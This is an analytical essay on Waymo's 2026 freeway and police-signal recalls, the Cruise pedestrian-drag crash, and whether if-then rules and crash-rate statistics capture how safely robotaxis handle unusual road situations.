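It didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones a few days later. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but links to the recall report. If the June update fixed the ranking as Waymo described, the later incidents suggest that the remaining problem is mainly recognition. To recognize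 a closed lane, the car has to detect the cones, work out that they form a line, and determine which side of the line is closed.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads, by contrast, involved too weak a response to a hazard the software had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down for a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but still not stop.

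### A ban as an if-then rule

The DMV's freeway restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A spokesman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

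Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order covered only California. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

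In effect, the regulator and the company replaced a difficult judgement with the rule "if the road is a freeway, do not use it." The rule is crude because it blocks many harmless trips to prevent a few dangerous ones, but a car can apply it from a map without interpreting traffic cones.

Even a rule to follow police directions can conflict with another rule. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert traffic onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. An officer's directions normally take precedence over signs and traffic rules, but a restriction on the company's permit is neither a sign nor a traffic rule. Somebody would have to decide which prevails, preferably before a robotaxi encounters the conflict on the road.

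### A police traffic break

In November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 near San Francisco tried to get past a line of patrol cars. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) was running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic with their lights on, often weaving across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road for removing debris or dealing with a crash.

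The incident more likely happened on Friday 6 November than on Tuesday 10 November. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives the earlier date. Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) gives the later one, which is when a television station shared the video. Rivers places the incident one day after three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, an event that Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November.

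The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Maxwell notes that it used its turn signal at one point, and Rivers says it drove briefly on the shoulder. Officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap. The robotaxi eventually returned to the queue.

A driver may normally go around slow traffic when there is a safe way past. Here that permission conflicted with the duty to obey the police, which clearly takes priority in law. But the police gave their instruction through the movement of their patrol cars, not through an officer's hand signal, so a rule such as R3, "if an officer signals, follow the signal", helps only if the software classifies that movement as a signal.

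The car may have hesitated because it failed to recognise the instruction, or because it recognised the police but still put progress first. Potter gives the CHP's account of the incident but no technical explanation from Waymo.

Hogan concludes that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. Police were improvising a temporary speed limit, and no obvious ruleset covered it. When he first encountered a traffic break in California, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway.

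That example supports his point about judgement less than it seems to, because Hogan's own response would make a decent if-then rule: "if a police car with its lights on is weaving across the lanes ahead, stay behind it." An engineer who had thought of the situation could easily have written this rule. It is harder to write rules for improvised situations that nobody has thought of yet.

California has given officials a way to avoid some of this interpretation. Maxwell writes that under rules in force since July 2026, local officials can order companies in an emergency to clear their cars from a designated area within two minutes. Companies must also run an emergency line that connects first responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds. An order to clear an area gives the company an explicit condition, such as a boundary on a map, so the car doesn't have to infer it from flashing lights.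 The officers used no such channel during the traffic break. According to Potter, the CHP had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

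This looks like the problem with rules that have no memory. If the car tests R3 only against the present scene, R3 stops applying as soon as a lorry drives between the car and the officer. The traffic light or the ordinary right-of-way rule then takes over. The officer's order should last longer than the car's view of the officer:

```
always ( no officer has waved the car on
         since an officer signalled it to stop
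         => stay stopped )
```

A state machine with a mode called "held by an officer" would work just as well.

Under the improved rule, a robotaxi will wait at a green light indefinitely if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves, because nobody will wave it on. The designer could end the order when the officer stops directing traffic, but a car that has lost sight of the officer can't check that, so someone has to decide how long the order lasts once the officer is out of view.

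Of these incidents, this one best supports the argument for more expressive rules, though only indirectly. Waymo's brief description is equally consistent with a car that failed to retain the order and one that retained it but stopped following it too soon.

### Dark signals and a pedestrian under the car

The law is simpler when a traffic signal has lost power. California requires drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's cars normally do this, but many froze in place during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025 (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). They had been asking remote staff for confirmation at junctions.

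The weakness was in the procedure for handling uncertainty, which has a car stop and request help from staff. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, and no stronger rule overrode it. The procedure is cautious when one car meets one broken light, but when the power fails across a city, many cars request help at once, the staff can't answer them all quickly, and the waiting cars block the streets.

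In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Two reasonable norms applied after the crash: a car should clear the lane after a minor collision, and it should stay still if somebody may be trapped.

Cruise's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Even a perfectly ranked list of rules would probably have given the same bad result, because the software would have evaluated the condition for staying still as false. Cruise might have prevented this by making the car stay put by default after any collision with a person, and allowing it to move only once it had established that nobody was underneath. A programmer could write this defeasible rule as a plain conditional.

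### Why crash rates can still be low

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats alongside the recalls. Its meaning depends on how many miles it covers and which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison. Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison in 2025, based on 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes per mile with suspected serious injuries or worse than the benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, so the evidence about common kinds of crash should now be stronger. A rate based mostly on city streets is still weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

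A low crash rate is consistent with the recall reports, partly because most of these incidents involved no crash and so don't add to the crash count. According to Waymo, the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, and neither did the school-bus behaviour that led to the 2025 recall.

Unusual situations also make up a small share of the miles, so a low average crash rate can hide very bad handling of the norms that apply in them. In an invented example, human drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles in both ordinary and unusual situations, while robotaxis have 0.5 in ordinary driving. One mile in 10,000 involves an officer, a closed lane or something similar, and a robotaxi is 100 times as likely as a human driver to crash there. Robotaxis would then have 1,000 serious crashes per 100 million unusual miles. But only 10,000 of every 100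 million miles they drive would be unusual, which adds 0.1 crashes. Their total would be about 0.6 crashes per 100 million miles, 94% fewer than human drivers.

The absence of collisions so far isn't very reassuring either. If each closed-lane incident had an independent one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, the chance of 11 incidents without one would be 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The incidents were probably not independent, since seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day in May. Cars in a fleet share software, so if one makes a mistake, others that reach the same cones are likely to make it too. Maxwell reports that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000. That would multiply such incidents unless the software improves.

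Public incidents are, however, a biased sample, because people rarely upload videos of a robotaxi waiting properly behind a school bus. A CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarises, found hundreds of incidents in police reports, city complaints, lawsuits and social media videos. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of millions of rides, which is compatible with CNN's finding. Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher who spoke to CNN, thinks that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another.

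Some violations have little to do with conflicting norms. Waymo's cars collected 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Maxwell. About a quarter were for using spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and one stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. "If the space is for tour buses, do not stop there" is a simple conditional, and the spaces don't move. An out-of-date map, or a low priority for parking rules when a passenger wants to get out, is a likelier explanation for these tickets than a failure of if-then logic.

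Rates per encounter would be more informative than crash rates or lists of incidents. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. The recall report doesn't give that rate or the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 12 citations in seven weeks was worse than human drivers would have done.
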